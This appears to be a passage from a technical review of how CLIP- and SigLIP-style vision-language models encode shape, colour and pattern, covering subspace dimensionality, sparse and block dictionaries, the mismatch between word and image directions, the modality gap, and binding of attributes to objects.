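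The average absolute cosine between values of the same factor also depends on how many dimensions those values span. If all the values lie on one line, every cosine is 1 or −1, so the average is 1. If n values are equally far apart, every cosine is −1/(n − 1), so the average is 0.5 for three shapes, 0.2 for six and 0.015 for 68 animals. An average of 0.53 over many factors can come from a mix of factors whose values lie nearly on a line, such as position, and others whose values spread over many dimensions.

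ImageNet-AO, a collection of images with adjective-noun captions, has factors of the second kind. The researchers used its 80 most common adjectives and 80 most common nouns. Many combinations were missing, so they found the vector for each word by solving a system of linear equations instead of averaging. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, the average absolute cosine was 0.10 between two nouns, 0.14 between two adjectives, and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. The vectors for two kinds of object were nearly as different from each other as from the vector for an adjective, so a single "object direction" would miss almost all of the variation between objects.

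### Counting the dimensions

A direct way to count the dimensions of a factor is to apply principal component analysis to the vectors for its values. The first component is the direction along which these vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation. Uselis and colleagues counted the components needed to account for 95 percent of the variance.

Factors with a natural order needed at most four components and often only one or two. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, an open version of CLIP, the six sizes in dSprites needed one component, while the ten vertical positions in MPI3D needed four. Rotation followed a gently curving path in two dimensions. A concept with an obvious order can therefore need more than one dimension, because its values lie on a curve.

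Factors without a natural order needed more components. Uselis and colleagues suggest that such factors may combine several simpler attributes. This would make sense for animals, which differ in outline, proportions, posture and much else. The evidence for shape is more limited. The three shapes in dSprites can't occupy more than two dimensions in any model, so they can't show whether shape needs many. The six shapes in MPI3D allow up to five, and a set like FactorAtlas would allow up to seven.

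For PUG-Animal, the researchers compared how quickly the explained variance grew with the number of components in CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. For each factor, the curves were almost identical across the models, so the animal embeddings spread over a similar number of dimensions in each. The models may still arrange the animals differently, since two models could have the same curve even if one places a horse near a cow and the other places it near a dog.

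The number of dimensions depends on how it is measured. An explained-variance cutoff counts every included component equally, whether it is weak or strong. The stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the first component, needs no cutoff. The table applies both measures to invented variances for five shapes, which can have at most four components. The variances add up to 100.

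| Variance along the four components | Components for 95 percent | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| 96, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 60, 30, 6, 4 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 4 |

In the middle row, someone could report either three dimensions or fewer than two. A stable rank near 1 means that one direction dominates, but the others can still matter, since two shapes might differ only along the second component. Publishing all the variances takes one more line and lets readers apply their own rule.

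### Principal components of paired differences

A concept can also need more dimensions when its effect varies among pairs, which an average hides. In the example z = (s, t, st), turning a cone into a cube adds (2, 0, 2) to z for a red object and (2, 0, −2) for a blue one. Shape looks one-dimensional when these changes are averaged, but together they span two dimensions.

Principal component analysis of these paired differences would show this. In the example, two components each account for half of the squared length. If every pair moved by the same vector, a single component would account for all of it.

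The components should be computed from the raw differences. Standard software subtracts the mean first, but the mean of the paired differences is the concept direction itself. Subtracting it from the two vectors above leaves (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2), whose single component is unrelated to the average effect of shape.

It helps to use both methods because they measure different things. The averages show how the typical cube, cone and torus are arranged, and the paired differences show how much the effect of changing the shape depends on the rest of the picture. If the averages give two dimensions and the paired differences give twenty, shape has a simple structure on average, but changing it affects individual images in complicated ways.

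Noise also adds dimensions. A mean over a few scenes still contains traces of their lighting and poses, which can look like extra components of shape. A simple check is to estimate the subspace from some scenes and compute the shape means again from others. If P projects onto the estimated subspace and m_c is the new mean for shape c minus the new overall mean, the share of the variance that the subspace captures is

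Σ ‖P m_c‖² / Σ ‖m_c‖²

where the sums run over the shapes. Adding real dimensions raises this share noticeably, but adding noise dimensions hardly changes it.

### A subspace from the names of the values

It is also possible to build a subspace without any images by using the text embeddings of all the shape names. Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations*, used two such projections as baselines for a trained method. If the rows of A are the embeddings of the names and v is an image embedding written as a row, the projections are

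v₁ = (vAᵀ)A  and  v₂ = (vAᵀ)(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

The first adds up the name vectors, each weighted by its match with the image, so anything the names share counts several times. The second corrects for this overlap and gives the closest point to v in the subspace.

They tested these projections on Clevr-4, a set of synthetic scenes that vary in color, number of objects, shape and texture, with ten values for each. The task was to group the images by one attribute at a time. With CLIP's original embeddings, the average accuracy over the four attributes was 48.8 percent. It rose to 56.4 percent with the first projection and 60.3 percent with the second. A transformation trained on labeled images reached 73.0 percent.

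The improvement suggests that the names of a factor's values pick out a useful part of the space, at least on average over these four attributes. The higher accuracy of the trained transformation suggests that the names miss something or bring in something irrelevant. We can't infer from this accuracy how many dimensions shape needs, because the transformation can change the whole embedding, not just a small subspace.

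### Dictionary learning

All of these methods require someone to choose the factors first. Dictionary learning instead takes a large collection of embeddings and looks for a set of directions such that each embedding can be rebuilt from only a few of them. This is attractive because the model may not divide images into shape, color and material as people do.

The sparse autoencoders that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained on CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are one form of dictionary learning. The researchers also trained them on AIMv2, a model that learns by predicting sequences instead of matching pairs, and used 600,000 embeddings from MS-COCO. Each autoencoder represents an embedding as

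e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

where the d's are learned directions and the z's are activations, which can't be negative. A one-layer network computes the activations and sets all but the largest to zero. It applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated image can use more directions than a simple one.

If the directions are a property of the model, retraining the autoencoder should recover them. The researchers trained five autoencoders on SigLIP 2 from different random starting points, each with 4,096 directions. For each pair of runs, they matched the directions one to one to maximize total similarity. The average similarity was 0.16, far below the 0.92 reported earlier for the 512 most active directions.

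Across seven training mixtures of images and captions, a larger share of either type produced more directions for that type, but the most active directions remained similar. The directions that reappear after retraining are therefore the common ones. A direction for "torus" would probably not be among them if it were learned from everyday photographs and captions, where the shape is rare.

Sparse autoencoders also have difficulty with concepts that need several dimensions. An autoencoder could give three equally distinct shapes one direction each, so that a picture of a single object would activate only one of the three. This code is efficient, but it doesn't show that the three directions represent values of the same factor. An autoencoder might also divide a factor that follows a curve, such as rotation, among several directions that each cover part of it. In *LINSLOT*, Gandhi, Giri and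 colleagues (2026) cite other work to argue that the individual directions of sparse autoencoders fail to capture all the values of a factor.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

Block-sparse methods replace the single directions with small subspaces. If the columns of D_g span the subspace of block g and z_g is a short vector of coordinates within it, the approximation becomes

e ≈ D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

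with only a few of the z_g different from zero. The method limits the number of active blocks but lets the coordinates within an active block take any values. A cube, a cone and a torus could then be three points in one block, and a rotating object could trace a curve in another.

Gandhi and colleagues object that grouping directions in this way assumes that each attribute is present in only some of the images. Every object has a shape and a color. If the blocks for both are active in every image, the method could put one dimension of shape and one of color into each block without changing the number of active blocks, so counting active blocks would not separate the two factors. The objection is weaker for attributes such as stripes, which many objects lack.

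Their own method assumes that every factor is always present and that its values form clusters. They developed it for slot models, which give each object in a scene a separate vector, so its results don't carry over directly to CLIP or SigLIP. But their proof that the method can recover the factors requires that no factor's number of values equal the product of the numbers for two others. Presumably this reflects a general difficulty: without labels, six clusters from one factor with six values may look the same as six clusters from two factors with two and three values.

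Controlled images with labels remove this ambiguity, because the experimenter knows which pictures differ only in shape. They can also test a dictionary that somebody else trained without labels. Passing a crossed image set through the autoencoder gives the average activation of each direction for every shape, hue and scene. A researcher can then select the directions that respond mainly to shape and check how much of the variance between the shape means lies in the subspace they span. If the share is high on images not used for the selection, the dictionary captures the shape subspace, even though it didn't group the directions. If the share is low, the training photographs may have contained too few of these shapes for the dictionary to learn them. Retraining it on embeddings that include rendered images would test that explanation.

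## Whether word directions and image directions coincide

If a model sorts average cubes and cones correctly by name, its word direction and image direction are less than 90 degrees apart, but training guarantees little more than that. To see how much the difference matters, Jeon and colleagues searched the same pictures with a word and then with other pictures. They used FactorAtlas, their crossed set of rendered objects, and seven models from the CLIP and SigLIP families.

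### Searching with words and with images

The researchers made two queries for each value of each factor. For cubes, the word query averages the text embeddings of "cube", "a cube" and "an object shaped like a cube". The image query averages the embeddings of the cubes in the estimation scenes. Both queries have length one. They assigned every image from the test scenes to the value whose query matched it best. The table gives the percentage of correct assignments, averaged over the seven models.

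| Factor | Word queries | Image queries |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 67.8 | 81.5 |
| Hue | 59.9 | 83.5 |
| Pattern | 59.8 | 90.7 |

The image embeddings therefore separate the values better than the word queries do. But some of the difference may come from misplaced thresholds rather than different directions. The model chooses between "cube" and "cone" by checking whether an image scores above zero on the difference between the two queries, and nothing in the text embeddings makes zero the right boundary. If "cone" gave every image a slightly higher score for reasons unrelated to shape, the model would call many cubes cones even if the word direction were perfect. Image queries mostly avoid this problem because the midpoint between two vectors of length one always scores zero on their difference.

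Ranking avoids the threshold problem. Jeon and colleagues also sorted all the test images by how well they matched one query. They calculated the share of correct images in the ranking up to and including each correct image, then averaged these shares to get the average precision. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.125 when there are eight equally common shapes. The mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of these scores over all the values of a factor.

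By this measure, the image queries lose most of their advantage over the words. For patterns in SigLIP2 Base, the image query scored 0.649 and the word 0.635, although the image queries had assigned 92 percent of images correctly and the words 68 percent. This is probably because an average image includes the large component that all images share, so it ranks typical pictures highly whatever their pattern. The one-against-the-rest direction described earlier removes most of that component by subtracting the average of the other values. Used alone as a query, this direction scored 0.870 for pattern, 0.833 for hue and 0.812 for shape, compared with 0.635, 0.678 and 0.702 for the words.

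The comparison still somewhat favors the images, because the embedding of a single word includes everything the word shares with its alternatives. The closest text counterpart would be the embedding of "cube" minus the average embedding of the other seven shape names, which might narrow the gap.

### Adding an image direction to a word

To test whether a word misses information that the images contain, Jeon and colleagues add the image direction d to the word query q:

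q′ = norm(q + αd)

Here norm rescales the result to length one, and α ≥ 0 sets how far the query moves. They call this matched visual grounding because "cube" receives the cube direction and "cone" receives the cone direction.

They also prove that the step can't reduce a certain margin, namely how much better the query matches the average cube than it matches the other shapes on average. The margin is proportional to the query's inner product with d. If that product starts at c = q·d, it becomes

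q′·d = (c + α) / √(1 + 2αc + α²)

The numerator is the inner product of q + αd with d, and the denominator is the length of q + αd. The derivative of this expression with respect to α is (1 − c²)/(1 + 2αc + α²)^(3/2), which is positive unless q points in exactly the same direction as d or the opposite one.

If the word initially points slightly away from the concept, with c = −0.1, the margin reaches zero at α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, the inner product is 0.4/√1.15, or about 0.37, and the new query still has a cosine of 0.89 with the original word. At α = 1, the query is equally close to the word and the image direction, and at larger α it is closer to the image direction.

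The guarantee is modest, since moving a query toward d raises its score on d. It covers only the average of the alternatives in the estimation images, so a "cube" query could still start to favor prisms. Only an experiment can show whether adding d helps the query find more cubes in new scenes. Jeon and colleagues chose α for each factor on the tuning scenes, then measured mAP on the test scenes. Each cell shows the result for the word alone, followed by the result with the direction added.

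| Model | Shape | Hue | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.519 → 0.723 | 0.649 → 0.809 | 0.361 → 0.830 |
| EVA02-B/16 | 0.563 → 0.804 | 0.586 → 0.796 | 0.515 → 0.843 |
| FG-CLIP Base | 0.599 → 0.740 | 0.678 → 0.892 | 0.555 → 0.848 |
| SigLIP SO400M | 0.730 → 0.850 | 0.667 → 0.825 | 0.663 → 0.891 |
| SigLIP2 Base | 0.702 → 0.813 | 0.678 → 0.854 | 0.635 → 0.878 |
| SigLIP2 Large | 0.744 → 0.837 | 0.590 → 0.736 | 0.620 → 0.875 |
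| SigLIP2 SO400M | 0.764 → 0.851 | 0.488 → 0.592 | 0.621 → 0.867 |
| Average | 0.660 → 0.803 | 0.619 → 0.786 | 0.567 → 0.862 |

Adding the image direction improved all 21 results. For pattern, the models' scores range from 0.36 to 0.66 when searched by word, but only from 0.83 to 0.89 with the direction added. Their image encoders therefore separate the patterns about equally well, but the models differ in how well their word directions match the image directions. For hue, however, SigLIP2 SO400M reaches only 0.59 even with the image directions, so its image encoder probably separates these hues less clearly.

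Scores also vary widely by word. Averaged over the models, the score for "torus" rose from 0.885 to 0.999, "cube" from 0.551 to 0.823 and "triangular prism" from 0.261 to 0.466. "Speckled" started at 0.077, below the 0.10 expected from a random ranking, and reached 0.547. Only "teal" got worse, by about 0.01.

### What the improvement depends on

Simply moving words from the text region toward the image region accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Jeon and colleagues tested this by moving each word toward the average image of its value, without subtracting the alternatives. This raised mAP to 0.701 for shape, 0.632 for hue and 0.689 for pattern, well short of the results with the directions. The test with swapped directions, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

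Changing the wording didn't close the gap between words and image directions either. With five different phrasings in SigLIP2 Base, the shape words scored between 0.642 and 0.704, and adding the image direction raised all five to 0.813. Averaging each pattern word with two synonyms, such as "banded" and "lined" for "striped", lowered the score from 0.635 to 0.512.

The phrasing hardly affects the shape score because the word contributes almost nothing once the direction is added. The chosen α for shape was 2.90, which puts the query much closer to the image direction than to the word. The direction alone scored 0.812, compared with 0.813 for the combination. The word matters more when there are few images to learn from. With one image per shape, the direction alone scored 0.524 and the combination 0.718. Across all three factors, 32 images per value gave about four-fifths of the full improvement.

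The faded patterns described earlier show how the improvement depends on what is visible.

| Pattern strength | Word alone | Word plus direction | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.635 | 0.878 | 0.243 |
| 0.50 | 0.590 | 0.845 | 0.255 |
| 0.20 | 0.519 | 0.774 | 0.255 |
| 0.10 | 0.416 | 0.659 | 0.243 |
| 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

The improvement stays at about 0.25 until a tenth of the pattern is left, then disappears with the pattern itself.

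### One correction for all the words

The text embeddings might be arranged correctly relative to one another but rotated relative to the image embeddings. A single linear map applied to every text embedding would then correct them all. Jeon and colleagues trained such maps on images and captions from the estimation scenes, using captions with one wrong value as counterexamples. They trained one map for all three factors and a separate map for each.

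| Query | Shape | Hue | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.660 | 0.619 | 0.567 |
| Shared map | 0.739 | 0.528 | 0.779 |
| Separate map for the factor | 0.762 | 0.580 | 0.806 |
| Word plus image direction | 0.803 | 0.786 | 0.862 |

The maps recover much of the difference for shape and pattern but make hue worse. Adding the image directions after the separate maps raised the average over the three factors from 0.716 to 0.806, slightly below the 0.817 that the image directions achieved without any map. So the maps correct part of the mismatch that the image directions also correct, and they add nothing once those directions are available.

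A simpler map shows the geometry better. On SigLIP2 Base, the researchers fitted an orthogonal map between the words and the average images of the same values. Such a map leaves the angles between the words unchanged. They could blend its output with the original embeddings, in a proportion chosen on the tuning scenes. The map for shape raised mAP from 0.702 to 0.789, more than three-quarters of the improvement from adding the directions. The eight shape words therefore seem to be arranged roughly correctly but in the wrong orientation. However, a rotation fitted to only eight points in several hundred dimensions has a lot of freedom, and the test used the same eight shapes. Fitting the map to six shapes and testing it on the other two would give much stronger evidence.

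### Combinations and photographs

A search for a striped red cube has to match all three words at once. Jeon and colleagues converted each image's matches into probabilities within each factor, then added the weighted logarithms of the probabilities for the three requested attributes. They searched sets of 960 images containing every combination once. With words alone, the right image came first in 35.7 percent of searches and among the top five in 71.4 percent. With the directions added, it came first in 71.1 percent and among the top five in 96.2 percent. Each picture contained only one object, so the searches did not test whether the model could match a color to the right object.

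The method also helped with photographs when the researchers estimated new directions from each collection. Mean average precision rose from 0.526 to 0.760 for textures, from 0.581 to 0.762 for patterns on clothes, from 0.262 to 0.369 for the length of dresses, and from 0.624 to 0.860 for materials such as wood and metal. It rose less for shoe materials, from 0.639 to 0.697, and one of the seven models didn't improve.

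Directions from rendered images can also work on photographs. Jeon and colleagues applied the FactorAtlas directions for plain, striped, checkered and dotted surfaces to photographs of clothes, and mAP rose from 0.583 to 0.719, although no clothing photographs were used to fit the directions. The result varied by pattern, and 20 of the 28 combinations of model and pattern improved. None of the properties tested in photographs is a kind of shape, except dress length, which is a matter of proportion.

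### Retrieval doesn't measure the angle

These results show that the images contain information about shape that the words don't capture. They don't measure the angle between the two directions, because retrieval also depends on what else varies in the images.

Suppose the image direction is d = (1, 0) and the word query is q = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. If every image has the same second coordinate, the word query ranks the images perfectly. If lighting changes the second coordinate a lot, the query ranks them mostly by lighting. The angle is 53 degrees in both cases, but adding d to the query helps only in the second. The improvement could therefore be small even when the angle is large, or large when the angle is moderate but the images have a lot of irrelevant variation.

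The cosine between two contrasts directly measures how closely the word and image directions coincide. The first contrast is the text embedding of "cube" minus the average text embedding of the other shape names, and the second is the same contrast computed from the crossed images. The value c in the guarantee isn't this cosine, because q is the full embedding of a word and still contains what all the shape names share.

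The word direction and image direction for a concept could differ for several reasons. Captions may rarely mention a property, so training does little to connect it with a word. This would fit the results for "speckled" and "plain", which did badly with word directions and much better with image directions, although nobody counted how often these words occur in the training captions. A word direction can also reflect the word's other meanings and common associations, such as jewelry for "ring". Each encoder may also represent a change of shape partly through features that the other encoder lacks.

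### Features found only in images or only in text

The last explanation involves the modality gap. In 2022, Liang and colleagues described image and text embeddings as occupying two separate narrow cones, and tried shifting them so that their means coincided. If the gap were only a constant shift, it would cancel when subtracting one text embedding from another, or one image embedding from another, so it couldn't explain why word and image directions differ.

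In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the gap involves more than a shift. They trained sparse autoencoders on a million embeddings from each of six CLIP and SigLIP models. They assumed that a feature shared by images and text should have the same average squared activation in both, so they added a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar activations.

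The reward could have produced shared features that the model doesn't have, so the researchers tested it on artificial data with known features. When images and texts had identical features, the autoencoder with the reward recovered them better than an ordinary one, with an average error of 0.18 instead of 0.40. When the corresponding features differed between images and texts, the two autoencoders did equally well, so the reward apparently hadn't produced false shared features.

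In the real models, most of the learned features responded to both images and text. A few responded to only one, but very strongly. Some of these seemed nearly constant for their modality, and others captured things like badly cropped pictures or the way names appear in text. Removing all the one-modality features made the image and text embeddings overlap almost completely, whereas shifting the means had left them clearly separated.

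If these features were irrelevant to matching, removing them shouldn't affect retrieval. Removing them barely changed recall for SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and the larger OpenCLIP model, but lowered it by about 0.02 for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and by 0.125 for CLIP's ViT-B/32, so the separation is cleaner in some models than in others. Dhimoïla and colleagues also worked with the autoencoders' reconstructions, which account for roughly 74 to 89 percent of the variance in the embeddings. The remaining variance could include information that matters for shape.

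A small example shows how such features could change a concept's direction. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, the first used for both images and text, the second only for images and the third only for text. If changing a cone to a cube adds (1, 1, 0) to the image embedding and (1, 0, 1) to the text embedding, the cosine between the two changes is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Keeping only the shared number makes the changes identical. If the image-only part were twice as large, the cosine would fall to 0.32, even though the shared parts would still be equal.

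This is still only a possible mechanism, because the study didn't compare shape directions. The researchers did test a related edit, adding the embedding of a phrase that asked for blue instead of red to the embedding of a ruby picture. The result lay far from any real image embedding, but it was closer when they added only the phrase's shared features. The score, where lower is more realistic, fell from 0.97 to 0.77 in CLIP's ViT-B/32 and from 0.99 to 0.61 in SigLIP 2. Any method that removes what all texts have in common would produce some of this improvement, because the edit added one whole text embedding instead of a difference between two.

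### What the projection matrices let through

CLIP's two learned projection matrices offer another place to look for the mismatch. If f is the output of the image network and g the output of the text network before projection, the inner product in the joint space is

(W_i f)·(W_t g) = fᵀ Ψ g,  with Ψ = W_iᵀ W_t

Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCLIP*, break Ψ into its singular directions. Each pairs a direction u in the image network's output with a direction v in the text network's output, and has a strength σ:

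fᵀ Ψ g = Σⱼ σⱼ (uⱼ·f)(vⱼ·g)

If σ is small, a change in the image along u barely affects its match with any text. The change can still move the image's embedding, because W_i may map it to directions in the shared space that W_t hardly reaches. An image query could then detect a difference that no word would detect. This would produce the kind of result that Jeon and colleagues found, although *IsoCLIP* doesn't test whether shape lies along such directions.

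In several CLIP models, the strengths were roughly equal across a wide middle band and changed sharply in about the first and last 50 directions. Magistri and colleagues tested 50 directions from each part and found that the middle ones worked far better than those at either end for finding similar images or similar texts. The strongest directions harmed image search more and the weakest harmed text search more, which suggests that the strongest mainly represent variation in text and the weakest mainly represent variation in images.

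In CLIP's ViT-B/16, removing the directions at both ends raised the average mAP for finding similar images from 46.3 to 52.8 percent over 13 collections, and for finding similar texts from 37.3 to 41.2 percent over three. This needs no training because the matrices alone determine the directions, but the number to remove must be chosen.

However, the same change made it harder to find images from text. Features specific to one modality can usually be removed without much loss, but a singular direction can mix several features, and the researchers chose the cutoffs to improve searches within one modality. The ends of the range may therefore include information that connects words to images as well as variation specific to one modality. If the two shape directions agree better after being projected onto the middle band, researchers should check that the words still retrieve the right images.

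*IsoCLIP* also helps explain why average images give weak rankings. CLIP's loss has no term that compares one image with another, so two pictures of cubes can have a high or low similarity because of factors that have little to do with their captions. Subtracting the average of the other shapes removes many of those factors without changing the projection matrices.

### Colors and shapes in scenes with several objects

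If a picture contains only one object, a model can identify a red cube by detecting that red and cube are both present. If it contains a red cube and a blue cone, the model must also match each color to the right shape, which researchers call binding. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this by giving CLIP a picture of two objects and two captions, one correct and one with the colors or other attributes swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 58 percent of the time for simple rendered solids, and 53 and 50 percent of the time for two sets of rendered animals. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

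Yet the embeddings from each encoder contained the information. The researchers trained linear probes to report the attribute of a named object, such as the color of the cube, and tested them on combinations missing from the training data. The probes were right 95 to 99 percent of the time for image embeddings and at least 99 percent for text. Guessing would be right 12 or 25 percent of the time. A more demanding baseline comes from encoders trained to recognize attributes without linking them to objects, where probes were right 66 percent of the time for images and 85 percent for text. CLIP's image result is well above this baseline, and the gap is smaller for text.

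In another test, which avoided naming objects, the researchers gave CLIP crowded pictures of green spheres and red cubes, half of which also contained a single red sphere. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected the red sphere with more than 80 percent accuracy in pictures with up to 35 objects, but detection using captions was no better than chance. Adding the sphere would hardly have changed a record of which colors and shapes were present, so the embedding must contain some information about how colors and shapes go together.

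Koishigarina and colleagues also measured the cosine between the weights of the image probes and the text probes. It was 0.20 for the solids and 0.18 and 0.09 for the animals, which corresponds to angles of 78 to 85 degrees. These are the closest results in this work to a measured angle between word and image directions, but they are for attributes of particular objects in two-object scenes, not for shape in general. The weights are also directions for reading an attribute from an embedding, which can differ from the direction the embedding moves when the attribute changes. Images vary in lighting and position and captions don't, so the weights could differ even if changing the attribute moved image and text embeddings in the same direction.

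The researchers then trained one linear map for the text embeddings, using swapped captions as counterexamples. The cosines rose to between 0.65 and 0.78, and accuracy in choosing between captions reached 94 to 97 percent. On everyday photographs, training the map on MS-COCO raised accuracy on captions with swapped parts from 62 to 74 percent in one benchmark. Classification of single objects became slightly worse. Since neither encoder changed, missing information alone can't explain the original failure on the rendered scenes.

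### Why adding up concepts loses the pairing

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that the embedding of a picture of two objects is roughly the sum of two object vectors. In the animal set without positional shortcuts, such sums explained 84 percent of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings when the object vectors could depend on position. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the edited embeddings behaved like those of scenes with the new object.

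If each object vector were just a color vector plus a shape vector, binding would be impossible:

(red + cube) + (blue + cone) = (blue + cube) + (red + cone)

The two scenes would have identical embeddings. They would lack a term that multiplies shape by color, like the third number in the earlier example z = (s, t, st). In that example, a red cube (1, 1, 1) plus a blue cone (−1, −1, 1) gives (0, 0, 2), while a blue cube (1, −1, −1) plus a red cone (−1, 1, −1) gives (0, 0, −2), so the scenes differ only in the third number.

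CLIP's image embeddings have some such extra part. Sums of separate concept vectors explained 71 percent of the variance, while object vectors explained 84 percent. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from the image embeddings, a probe could no longer identify the individual concepts (accuracy fell from 94 to 5 percent), but it could still identify the objects 85 percent of the time, down from 96. This is less striking because object accuracy fell even less in an untrained network, from 71 to 66 percent.

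The researchers think CLIP's text and image embeddings don't match because neither encoder combines colors and shapes by a simple rule. If each combination has its own peculiar vector, the text encoder has no general rule to match. To test this, they trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its concepts, then checked the predictions on objects left out of training. The predicted embeddings usually showed the right concepts, but the predicted image embeddings showed the right objects less than 20 percent of the time.

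The linear map that repaired the choice between captions is evidence against a strong version of this account. If the extra parts in text and images were completely unrelated, the map could have worked only by memorizing combinations of color and shape in its 590,000 parameters. Testing it only on objects whose color and shape never occurred together in training would help show whether it did.

Models like these can learn a simpler rule. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them on objects whose combinations had never appeared in training. In the main experiments, the scenes were lists of symbols instead of pictures. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to identify new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30 percent was usually enough, though with 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance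 to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30 to 40 percent.

For two objects with colors c₁ and c₂ and shapes s₁ and s₂, the formula that best described the successful models was

e ≈ u(c₁) + u(s₁) + u(c₂) + u(s₂) + v₁(c₁) ⊙ v₁(s₁) ⊙ v₂(c₂) ⊙ v₂(s₂)

where u and v are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies them number by number. The sum records which concepts are present, and the product records how they are paired. Across about 500 models, those that fitted the formula better also tended to recognize new objects better. Fitted to CLIP's embeddings, the same formula recovered the colors and shapes in a scene but almost never which color belonged to which shape.

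## Whether a shape direction measures only shape

A direction that perfectly separates rendered cubes from rendered cones can still be a poor measure of shape. Calling it a shape direction implies that it separates the shapes in the test, that only shape changes the score, and that the score matches what people mean by shape. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a detector of curved edges would separate spheres from cubes in any color, but it would also give a plate of spaghetti a high score.

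### Shapes that CLIP confuses

Cubes and cones are easy to tell apart. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used flat circles, squares, triangles, pentagons, hexagons and stars in seven colors. Each picture contained three shapes, which its caption listed, as in "blue circle, green star, red pentagon". Given a caption, CLIP ranked the right picture first at most 3.5 percent of the time. It systematically confused pentagons with hexagons and stars with triangles.

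CLIP's embeddings distinguished pentagons from hexagons when each picture contained only one shape, since a one-to-one matching between pictures and captions paired all of them correctly. Prakash and colleagues therefore attribute these errors to encoding several objects in one vector, which also causes the binding problem.

However, one-to-one matching is an easy test to pass. With two shapes, it succeeds whenever the difference between the image embeddings and the difference between the word embeddings are less than 90 degrees apart, even if both pictures are closer to the caption "hexagon". A more useful test for a shape direction would include pictures of a single pentagonal or hexagonal prism. Both prisms may get the same score on a direction computed from cubes and cones.

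### How much shape information can be recovered

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested models on shapes that mostly have no name. To make each shape, they took one color channel of a photograph, applied a random threshold and kept a connected region as the outline. In each test, the model had to pick which of three shapes was identical to a given one. For CLIP and DINOv2, they counted the picture whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the given picture's embedding as the model's answer.

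The researchers also trained a network to convert each embedding into one that reflects only shape, then repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 33 percent.

| Surfaces and backgrounds | Rotated | CLIP | CLIP with network | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colors | No | 98 | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| Uniform colors | Yes | 76 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
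| Textures | No | 48 | 73 | 42 | 65 |
| Textures | Yes | 40 | 80 | 35 | 63 |

People scored 100 percent in all four conditions, and so did a network trained directly on the images. Eppel and colleagues conclude that the CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings lack some of the shape information. The perfect scores show that the images contain enough information, but the network that worked from embeddings may have missed some of the information in them. That network lowered CLIP's accuracy from 98 to 95 percent on the easiest pictures, so it must discard some useful information. It also did better on textured shapes that were rotated than on those that weren't, although rotation should make matching harder. Its results are therefore a lower limit on what the embeddings contain.

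A single direction would probably do worse than this network at matching arbitrary outlines. But separating two known shapes is much easier, so the results don't rule out a good direction for cubes and cones. They do show that texture is the variation to worry about most. CLIP matched white shapes on black 98 percent of the time even when they were rotated, but it matched textured shapes only 48 percent of the time without rotation.

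### The same edit in different scenes

If embeddings were perfectly additive, changing one property would move every picture by the same vector. *StyleComposer* (Lee, Kang and Ahn, 2026) tested this for color and texture with CLIP's ViT-B/32. They generated five scenes, including a lighthouse, a cat and a ship, and rotated each scene's hues around the color wheel in 15-degree steps, producing 23 new versions of each. They also regenerated each scene in 12 styles, such as mosaic, felt and origami.

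Lee and colleagues subtracted the original embedding from that of each new version and scaled the difference to length one. For each scene, they averaged these differences into one color direction and one texture direction. The average cosine between directions from different scenes was 0.24 for color and 0.37 for texture, and they concluded that the effect of an edit depends on the scene.

The color result doesn't support this conclusion, because averaging over a full rotation doesn't produce a color direction. Suppose CLIP represented hue perfectly, as a position on a circle that all scenes share:

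h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ)

Rotating the hue by φ moves the embedding by h(θ + φ) − h(θ). The sideways movements from rotating by φ and by −φ cancel, which leaves only the movement toward the center of the circle. The average direction is therefore −h(θ), which points away from the scene's original hue. This is (−1, 0) for a scene that starts at (1, 0) and (0, −1) for one that starts at (0, 1). The cosine between these two directions is zero, even though both scenes use the same circle.

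The five scenes had different palettes, from teal and orange to purple and silver, so the average cosine should be low. Five evenly spaced starting hues would give −0.25. The measured value may be higher because hue rotations tend to make any scene look unnatural, which could move all the embeddings similarly. A better test would change every scene from the same hue to the same new hue, or compare the planes that the hue changes span in each scene.

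The texture comparison is fairer because every scene started as a photograph and went through the same 12 styles. But the generator redrew each picture, so other details may have changed. Even with a cosine of 0.37, averaging over scenes can give a useful direction. If each scene's direction is a shared part plus a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles, the shared part accounts for 37 percent of the squared length. An average over many scenes would keep the shared part and have a cosine of about 0.61 (√0.37) with each scene's direction.

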